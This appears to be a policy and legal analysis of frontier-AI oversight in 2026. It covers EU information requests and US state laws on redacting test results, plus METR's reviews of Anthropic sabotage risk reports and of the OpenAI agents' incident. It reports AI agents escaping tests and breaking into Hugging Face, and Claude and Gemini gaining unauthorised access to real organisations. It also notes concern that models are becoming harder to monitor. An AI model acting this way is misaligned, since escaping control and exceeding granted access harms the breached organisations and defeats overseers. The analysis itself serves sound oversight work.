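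The companies had already disclosed some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Euronews, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Euronews linked the requests to two sets of incidents that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security evaluations. Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the set-up and left the model with a real internet connection, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

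Virkkunen said on 9 November that the companies had answered the first letters, and that the AI Office had sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic the previous Friday. She wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek reported that the replies arrived on 24 November.

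Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. If nobody made a record, a binding request can still reveal that it is missing, which is itself a finding when the company has a duty to monitor its models.

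Virkkunen acknowledged that other companies had had incidents. Google, for instance, said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Yet as far as is publicly known, the November questions went only to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission may already have had enough information from Google, but without an explanation the choice looks uneven.

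Some October headlines, including the one on Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, said the EU was investigating the two companies, but the Commission had not yet opened a formal investigation under the Act. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that so far it had "only sent requests for information".

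### Do the rules cover a model still in testing?

Any proceedings would have to address an exemption in Article 2 for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If the exemption covers the summer's incidents, the companies could argue that the AI Office had no right to the related test records.

According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Act does not apply during testing, but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On this reading, Tern's failures inside Marlow's test network would be exempt until Tern attacked a company in Lyon. That reading is practical, but Article 2 doesn't explicitly contain such a condition. It excludes only testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, and Marlow could argue that it never intended to test Tern outside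 the simulation.

Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would have little purpose if a provider could ignore risks during that stage. Bloomberg's sources likewise described the possible infringement as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A court would have to reconcile the two articles.

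The break-in at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, when the duties were in force but the Commission could not yet impose fines. OpenAI could therefore also object to a penalty for anything it did before that power began on 2 August. The Commission could much more easily punish a misleading answer to a letter sent after that date, because it would not have to settle either dispute.

Several civil-society groups and researchers want the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. In an open letter that Uuk summarised, they argued that the strictest duties still depend on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs the means to check them. The Commission said in September that it was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).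 Until those environments are ready, the Commission may have a right to model weights but nowhere safe to keep them.

### Access to Mythos

The EU's experience with Anthropic's Mythos models shows that a legal power helps little before it takes effect. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Britain's AISI was the only body outside the United States known to have access, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. On 11 May a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that OpenAI was offering access to its models on its own initiative. tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima* reported that the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times by then but could not say whether it would get access.

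In June Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The terms were still open, including how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while ENISA used the model. The EU also had information to protect, because to look for flaws in its networks it would have to give an American company's model access to them.

Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* cites CNBC reporting that Anthropic had told the Commission it needed the US government's permission to share the model. That month the US imposed the export controls that took Mythos 5 offline worldwide. Euronews reported the Commission's response under the headline *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

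AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that by 10 September ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the talks over access had taken five months and that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra. By then Anthropic had launched the newer Mythos 5.1, which it gave only to American organisations.

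ENISA, which is separate from the AI Office, obtained the model through negotiation. There is no public evidence that the AI Office has tested any Mythos model itself or used Article 92 to demand access to one. The office could not have compelled access before August.

Even now, the AI Office's power over a model that Anthropic keeps out of Europe is doubtful, because a company becomes a provider by putting a model on the EU market. A developer might therefore escape the disclosure rules for its most dangerous model by not selling it in Europe, even though someone who stole the model could still use it to attack Europeans. The Commission could argue that the developer's other models bring it under the Act, but that wouldn't obviously give the AI Office power over the model held back.

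### When Washington has classified the results

Suppose the US National Security Agency runs Tern through its classified hacking benchmark, finds that it exceeds the secret threshold and tells two Marlow employees with security clearances. Marlow then sells Tern in Europe, and the AI Office sends a letter asking for the results of every hacking test, including those by outside evaluators. Marlow risks a European fine unless it answers fully, but its employees may commit a crime in the United States if it does. No case like this has become public.

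Much of the answer would not be secret. Under the 2009 US rules, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls, produced or commissioned. The main exception is nuclear weapons design, where American law can make information secret no matter who produced it. Marlow's score of 20 per cent came from its own tasks, so officials normally couldn't classify it, and Marlow couldn't use the NSA's secrecy as a reason to withhold its own hacking tests.

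The Code's redaction clause would protect Marlow if it redacted the agency's finding from its Model Report. But the Code is voluntary, and Article 91 has no matching exception if the Commission requests the finding by letter. Article 78 mentions classified information, but it governs how officials treat what they receive and doesn't excuse a company from sending it. Marlow's best defence would be that it had followed the Code, which the Commission must take into account when it sets a fine.

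The EU treaties let a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. France could invoke this for results it had classified on a Mistral model, but the United States could not. The United States would also be in a weak position to insist that its secrecy laws must always prevail abroad, because its Supreme Court held in 1987 that a French law against handing over documents did not stop American courts from ordering companies to produce them.

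A fine would still be hard to justify if Marlow marked what it had left out, named the law that required the omission and handed over everything else. The Commission would know what was missing and could look for it elsewhere. If Marlow sent only its 20 per cent and did not mention the other test, officials could mistake a reassuring number for all the evidence. The reply would be misleading even if every figure in it was correct. But the existence of the NSA's test might also be classified. Marlow could then say only that it could not confirm that its answer was complete, which would at least warn the AI Office.

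The two governments could communicate directly instead of through the company. Under a 2007 agreement, the EU and the United States protect classified information they exchange, and neither may pass it on without the other's consent. The NSA could use that channel to tell the Commission, without revealing the tasks, that Tern exceeded its threshold. It has no obligation to do so, and in September the White House reportedly tried to delay access to new models even for Britain, a much closer intelligence partner.

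Failing that, the AI Office can run its own hacking tests on Tern. It would lose the comparison with the American threshold but would learn how well the model can attack, which is mainly what it needs to know. Secret results are therefore manageable as long as the Commission can get the model. A harder conflict would arise if the US government again used export controls to forbid a developer to share a model that the Commission had ordered it to provide. The Commission could fine the developer or try to take the model off the European market, but officials still wouldn't learn what the model can do.

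## California, New York and Illinois: rules for what may be redacted

The EU's AI Office receives an unredacted copy of a developer's Model Report. California, New York and Illinois have weaker rules, under which the developer publishes a report, redacts what the law allows and keeps the full text. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois requires a yearly audit by an outsider who can read the full text, but these audits don't begin until 2028.

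### What California's developers must publish

The state's rules come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. They cover "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later refinement counts towards the total, so a company that used 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations for the original training and 0.3 × 10²⁶ for fine-tuning exceeds the threshold. The EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of California's threshold, so a model can require a Model Report under EU rules without being covered by SB 53.

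Only "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, have to publish anything about test results. By the time they release a model, they must publish a transparency report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can include this information in a system card instead of a separate report. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

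SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
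- escape from the control of the developer or user

Tern's mathematics scores therefore don't have to appear. Marlow could argue that some of Tern's hacking scores don't have to either, because a test of how much Tern helps a human hacker does not measure attacks without human oversight. The federal review, by contrast, focuses on hacking ability.

The deadline depends on when Marlow "deploys" Tern, which means making it available to a third party for use. Sharing it mainly for evaluation doesn't count, so Marlow can give Tern to CAISI or AISI without publishing anything. But if a trusted partner such as a hospital gets Tern 12 days before the public launch to look for weaknesses in its own network, it is using the model, and Marlow's report is probably due the day the hospital gets access.

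### Summaries the public never sees

Developers often use a model inside the company for weeks or months before selling it. Marlow must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that Marlow chooses and communicates in writing.

Three months is long compared with a release timetable. Suppose Marlow assesses Tern's internal use six weeks before launch. If its reporting dates come every 13 weeks and are unrelated to the launch, the chance that one falls within those six weeks is 6 in 13, or 46 per cent. More often than not, the state would receive the summary after Tern went on sale.

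SB 53 also gives the office little to do with the summaries. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. It must review reports of serious incidents, but SB 53 does not require it to review the summaries or expressly let it request the tests behind them. The summaries are exempt from California's Public Records Act because, the legislature reasoned, disclosing such records could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A group like Protect Democracy, which is suing for the federal framework, would have very little basis for challenging a refusal to release them, because the exemption covers the whole class of document and the state need not show that a particular page is dangerous.

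An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publish these internal assessments, according to a later bill analysis by the California Legislature. Late amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### The grounds for redaction

A developer may redact documents that SB 53 requires it to publish where "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

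A black bar marked "confidential" would not meet this standard, because readers should learn what kind of material is missing and why. But the note explaining a redaction only has to include as much detail as the reason for the redaction permits. If federal law made even the existence of a test secret, as it might for the National Security Agency's benchmark, the note could be almost empty.

A developer's contracts with the federal government can also limit what it must disclose, because SB 53 gives way wherever it "strictly conflicts" with their terms. Marlow would normally have to disclose how far CAISI was involved in testing Tern. If its agreement with CAISI is a contract that forbids this disclosure, Marlow does not have to make it, even if nothing about CAISI's involvement is classified.

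SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. The ban applies to statements in blog posts and interviews as well as in the required reports. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances is not a violation.

### A test report with four sensitive passages

Suppose Marlow decides to publish its full test report on Tern as the transparency report. In the biology test, experts put 100 dangerous questions to Tern directly, and it answered 3. When they split each question into harmless-looking steps, it answered 38. The report contains four passages that Marlow's managers want to remove.

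The first is a dangerous two-page laboratory procedure that Tern wrote in answer to one of the questions. Marlow can clearly remove it on public safety grounds. The note could read, "We removed two pages containing a laboratory procedure that Tern wrote in the biology test, because it could help someone make a weapon." Marlow should leave in the finding that experts judged the procedure workable, because that finding doesn't help anyone carry it out. The case for redaction would be weaker if the same procedure were already in textbooks.

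The second passage describes an unpatched vulnerability that Tern found in another company's hospital software. Marlow would have to redact it on public safety grounds, because the cybersecurity ground protects only the developer's own cybersecurity. The public safety ground is adequate while hospitals are still exposed. Marlow's note could say that it removed the details of one unrepaired flaw to protect users of the software. The note can leave out the product's name, which might tell attackers where to look. Once the supplier has fixed the flaw, the reason for the redaction no longer applies, but SB 53 does not expressly require Marlow to restore the passage.

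Another page describes the method Marlow used to train Tern to find software flaws. SB 53 does not define a trade secret, but California's general definition, in section 3426.1 of the Civil Code, covers information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An unpublished training method can easily qualify. The note could read, "One page removed: a training technique that Marlow keeps secret from competitors." If the method included practice on tasks like those in the test, the note would also need to mention that practice, which Marlow can do without revealing the technique. Otherwise, readers would not know that a high score partly reflected the practice, and they would misunderstand the result.

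Marlow can't redact the embarrassing score, 38 out of 100, because embarrassment isn't a permitted ground, and a note explaining the redaction wouldn't change that. Its lawyers might try to call the score a trade secret, since knowledge of what fails can have commercial value, but the score reveals no technique that a rival could copy. They might also argue that publishing it would encourage attackers. That could justify removing the exact wording that got past Tern's refusals, but it is a poor reason to remove the score, which hospitals and governments can use to judge how much protection the refusals provide.

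However, Marlow has an easier way to avoid disclosing the 38, because SB 53 requires only summaries of the assessments and results. If Marlow published a two-page summary instead of the full report, it could leave out all four passages. It would have redacted nothing, so it would not have to provide a note. It could write that Tern "refused 97 per cent of dangerous biological questions", which is true of the direct questions. Averaging both tests would give 79.5 per cent and still hide the difference between them.

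The ban on misleading statements is the main protection against that kind of summary. The 97 per cent claim would probably break it, because a reader would conclude that Tern is much harder to misuse than Marlow knows it to be. But to enforce the ban, the Attorney General would first have to learn about the second test. The law's most detailed disclosure rule covers redactions, which are more honest than such a summary because readers can at least see that something is missing.

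### New York: the same redactions, a stronger office

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 finalizing New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and bringing it closer to California's law. The two laws now require identical transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The grounds for redaction, the explanatory note and the five-year rule are also the same, so Marlow could publish the same redacted report on Tern in both states.

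The laws differ in what officials can do. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers send it summaries of internal risk every three months, as they do in California, but a company that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to inform the state.

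New York's office may also pass the summaries to other government bodies. If it sent Marlow's to CAISI, for example, the copy would stay exempt from public-records requests. California's law expressly allows officials to forward incident reports and reports from employees, but has no such provision for the internal-risk summaries. California officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before forwarding anything, while New York officials "may consider" them.

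New York also requires developers to report serious incidents sooner. A developer has 72 hours from when it determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery. Both laws define these incidents narrowly, so a worrying test result would seldom qualify. For example, the theft of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury.

The most important difference may be New York's rulemaking power, which its office has yet to use. The Act lets the office consider additional reporting or publication requirements where these would help safety and transparency. It gives an open-ended list of examples, including sending companies' safety frameworks to the office. The office could therefore try to require unredacted copies of the transparency reports, though developers would probably object that the legislature had decided they should keep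 those copies themselves. California's emergency office has no comparable power, since SB 53 lets it write rules only about which federal incident-reporting standards can replace the state's.

### Illinois: an auditor who reads the full text

Illinois' SB 315, now *Public Act 104-0538*, uses the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, and adds an audit. The three state laws are nearly identical in most respects, and OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

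The Illinois law takes effect in two stages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Disclosure to the state and protection for whistleblowers start in January 2027, and the duties on safety frameworks and audits start a year later. From then on, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor once a year.

The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Marlow's auditor could therefore read the laboratory procedure, the software flaw and the training method. The words "reasonably necessary" may matter even more, because they could entitle the auditor to the figure of 38 out of 100 if Marlow had left it out of a summary rather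 than redacting it. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the developer may insist on reasonable security protocols, so the auditor might have to read the laboratory procedure in a locked room at Marlow's offices.

Developers are likely to publish one system card for the whole country. If they do, the Illinois auditor will see the text that is redacted for readers in California and New York, although neither state requires an audit.

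Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. McDermott says the auditor checks compliance with the whole Illinois law, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the audit covers the law's requirements on safety frameworks. If McDermott is right, an auditor who found that Marlow had blacked out the 38 without a valid ground should report a violation. If the audit covers only the safety framework requirements, the auditor could read the number, confirm that Marlow had run the test its framework promised, and have no duty to comment on the redaction.

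Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, says the Act requires a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report to be published within 30 days and sent to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Carahsoft's wording leaves open whether the officials receive the full report or the redacted one. Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois also requires developers to provide the summaries in their transparency reports in machine-readable form. That would make it easier to compare companies' claims.

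### California's audit laws of September 2026

California's legislature had considered a similar duty. The version of SB 53 that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed required yearly outside audits, but delayed them until 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law doesn't require audits, and a developer only has to describe its approach to using outside assessors.

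On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, called it a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. Neither law gives officials or the public a routine right to see unredacted test results.

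SB 813 requires a state agency to write, by January 2028, the criteria for officially designated "independent verification organizations". Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. These organisations must report to the agency and the legislature every year on their own methods, funding and independence, not on what they found at Marlow. They may redact those reports on the same grounds as developers, with the same explanatory note. The law offers developers a mild incentive to volunteer. If someone sues Marlow over harm that Tern caused, the fact that Marlow was audited to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

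From 2029, AB 1405 requires people who audit AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The report must describe any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. If Marlow had supplied only the version of Tern that refuses to hack, Marlow's board would read about that limitation, but its customers might not.

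Officials can obtain withheld material in one narrow case, when someone alleges that an auditor broke the rules. The agency can then get the information it reasonably needs to decide the allegation, which might include the evidence behind an audit. Auditors must keep that evidence for ten years, twice as long as developers must keep their unredacted text.

### Who checks the justifications

One objection to all three laws is that the developer judges its own redactions. Marlow decides whether a passage is a trade secret, writes the note and stores the original. In California and New York, no official has to approve the redaction or automatically receives the full text. A reader can tell if the note is missing or vague, but not if it is false. If Marlow blacked out the 38 and labelled it "a training technique", readers could not tell from the published page that the label was wrong.

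The best reply is that California's Attorney General could check the note later, because Marlow must keep the original for five years and an investigation could obtain it. A false note would be much harder to defend than an overcautious redaction, since the ban on misleading statements exempts only those made reasonably and in good faith. Managers also have a reason to be careful if they know that a court may read the passage.

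Employees are the most likely source of information that could start an investigation. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority. These staff are often the people who would know what was redacted. Late amendments removed contractors from this provision, so an outside biologist whom Marlow had hired to run the test would not have the same protection.

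The threat of a penalty is also weak, and bad publicity would probably worry Marlow more. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as "large", and 0.01 per cent for one with $10 billion. New York and Illinois allow $3 million for repeat violations, which is still only 0.03 per cent of the bigger company's revenue. The EU could fine that company up to 3 per cent.

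Illinois' audit addresses the objection more directly, because someone outside the company reads the text every year without waiting for a whistleblower. Cooley (2026) described the change as a move from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. But Marlow still chooses the auditor and can replace it next year, so an auditor that challenges too many redactions may lose a client. A developer can also invite an outside reader before 2028, as Anthropic has done with a risk report.

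With a modest change, Illinois could make the audit a real check on redactions. It could require the auditor to state whether each redaction fits the ground the developer claimed, without having to reveal the redacted text. Readers of Marlow's report would then learn from the auditor that the laboratory procedure, the software flaw and the training method were properly withheld, and that a fourth passage was not.

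## Redacted risk reports checked by an outside reader

In October 2025, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's redactions to a risk report, though no law required it. The report covered the risk that two of Anthropic's models would commit sabotage, and Anthropic removed some passages before publishing it. METR read the full text and told the public whether Anthropic had good reason to remove those passages.

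The passages stayed secret. The public had to take METR's word for its verdict, and METR depended on Anthropic for the documents.

### Anthropic's pilot report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They described the report as practice for rules Anthropic might adopt, and published it with two reviews, one by colleagues at Anthropic and one by METR.

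Anthropic gave a small METR team the draft report on 20 August, with the proposed redactions and replacement text, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It also gave the team its draft internal review, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind its decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold. The team could question staff on calls and in a shared Slack channel.

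Anthropic checked METR's review before publication because the two organisations had a nondisclosure agreement. METR understood informally that Anthropic would look for confidential information and would not judge the conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes. But an informal understanding would be weak protection if a company disliked a finding and called it confidential.

Anthropic asked METR to consider the scope of the redactions, the stated reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any redacted passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. The redacted passages covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. The public version marked each redaction in place. Anthropic said it made the redactions to prevent misuse and protect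 commercial information. METR accepted both reasons and thought publishing the passages would have brought little benefit or done harm.

METR recommended that Anthropic summarise its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and explain how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. The final report disclosed that METR had received an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as extra computing power, but it did not disclose the estimate.

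These were the only redactions METR considered material to its assessment, but METR could not directly verify the compute estimates. The public was therefore relying on METR, which was relying on Anthropic, for the most important withheld information. METR did learn how Anthropic had made the estimates and whether Opus 4's score on a programming test fitted earlier projections. These details would have made a false figure harder to defend, but they were not an independent measurement of compute.

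METR's questions also led Anthropic to correct a mistake. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning, which researchers read to understand what a model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report. A reader who only compared the redacted and unredacted texts would probably have missed the mistake.

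To check Anthropic's other answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR completed only one interview before publishing. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. If one employee in five knew of a problem, a single interview with a randomly chosen employee would miss it 80 per cent of the time, while ten such interviews would miss it about 11 per cent.

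METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low but thought Anthropic was too confident about what its tests and the models' written reasoning could rule out. It also complained that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, which probably depended on the company's own precautions.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime. The public got a better report but could not read METR's assessment of the first draft of Anthropic's report.

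### When Anthropic must call in a reviewer

Anthropic made outside review part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the version effective from July (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It may redact passages to comply with the law or its contracts, or to protect intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy.

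Anthropic's list of reasons for redaction is explicitly incomplete, so the company could add others, whereas the state laws allow redactions only on the grounds they name. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction but only "aims" to justify each one briefly, and it warns that the justifications will often be very general.

A full outside review is required only when a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model. A report is significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether its conclusions were right. To meet the "highly capable" condition, Anthropic must conclude that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in pace and automated research is a plausible cause.

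If Marlow adopted this policy and Tern fell short of that threshold, Marlow could black out most of its report without having to get an outside review. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, can request a review even when the policy doesn't otherwise require one. It has had this power over any Risk Report since April 2026, and it must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) record of changes to the policy. The AI blogger Zvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report.

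When a full review takes place, its terms are better than the pilot's. The reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic can withhold passages from them only to comply with the law or preserve its legal rights, so it can't withhold a passage just because it contains a trade secret. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report and can object if the public version is misleading.

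The timing is less satisfactory. The chief executive approves the report before it goes to the board, and the outside reviewers may not receive it until a week after the board does. They then have 30 days to comment, so the company could act before it hears a serious objection. Anthropic says it will try to move the outside review ahead of the board's.

### Reviews and redactions in 2026

In March 2026, METR published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). This solved a problem with the pilot by letting readers compare METR's judgements of the original and the revision.

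METR's May review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report was much harsher. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Its argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR (2026) criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. If METR could have said only "agree" or "disagree", readers would have missed the most useful finding, that Anthropic had not proved its case.

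This time Anthropic did not ask METR to judge specific redactions, and METR did not review what the company had left out, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). A reviewer who judges only marked redactions can miss material the developer never put in the report, and California's law has the same gap.

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next Risk Report, from August, and published the reviews on 20 October and 5 November. On 5 November it also published its conclusion that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had seen test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers.

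Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions. "We redacted a lot," he added, and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He gave two reasons for the redactions: the details were commercially sensitive, and they could show other developers how to speed up. The second reason could justify withholding even a technique with no commercial value. But it could also justify withholding most of the evidence needed to check a claim about speed, so the public had to rely on METR much more than it had in the pilot.

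METR's finding is also relevant to when outside review becomes compulsory, because one of Anthropic's tests for a "highly capable" model is a doubling in the pace of progress. METR compared the pace with that of a year earlier, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly to research, so the finding doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. McCandlish promised a company analysis of where Anthropic stood relative to the threshold.

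### Written assurances from OpenAI

METR had already tried a less demanding way to check facts it couldn't see. For its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, it asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that, if false, would make the test results misleading. OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence in its results, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

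METR published the similar list it gave Anthropic. One item was that METR's access was good enough to get results comparable to Anthropic's best internal results. Another was that Anthropic had not withheld anything else researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities.

Suppose a tester gets 46 out of 100 from Tern, but Marlow's engineers get 60 by giving the model a tool the tester doesn't know about. Marlow can leave the tool unmentioned unless it has to complete a checklist, in which case it must disclose the problem, refuse to answer or make a false statement. Disclosing the problem doesn't require Marlow to reveal how the tool works.

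But a company can only confirm what it knows, as Anthropic's mistake about its training showed. The public also can't read the answers. Sato, a METR employee, explained online that the published GPT-5 report left out details and wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions.

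OpenAI had more control over publication than Anthropic claimed in the pilot. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post about its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Lawyers normally check for trade secrets, but it is harder to see why a communications team, whose job is to protect the company's image, should approve an independent evaluation.

### Six days with the Hugging Face records

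After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let outsiders examine its internal records. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis (Fortune, 2026). Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI for six days without pay, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

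Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, covered events from 26 June to 13 July. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. This assurance is useful but weaker than marking every redaction, because the investigators decide what is important. A reader with a different question might need a passage they considered minor.

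Time was a bigger limitation. OpenAI first gave the investigators two days and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. If all three investigators had spent eight hours a day only reading messages, they would have had about seven seconds for each one. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers.

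METR has since called for outside investigators to have broader access, including permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Transcripts show what the agents did, but investigators are more likely to find out why if they can change the instructions and run the model again.

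### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that called for independent outside auditors.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic would pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. Several evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

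METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced in October, is much closer to the original promise. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues working on similar risks.

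Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports. It can ask METR to remove only narrow kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can then explain what sort of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. By contrast, SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit that does narrower reviews for Anthropic, needs the company's permission to publish.

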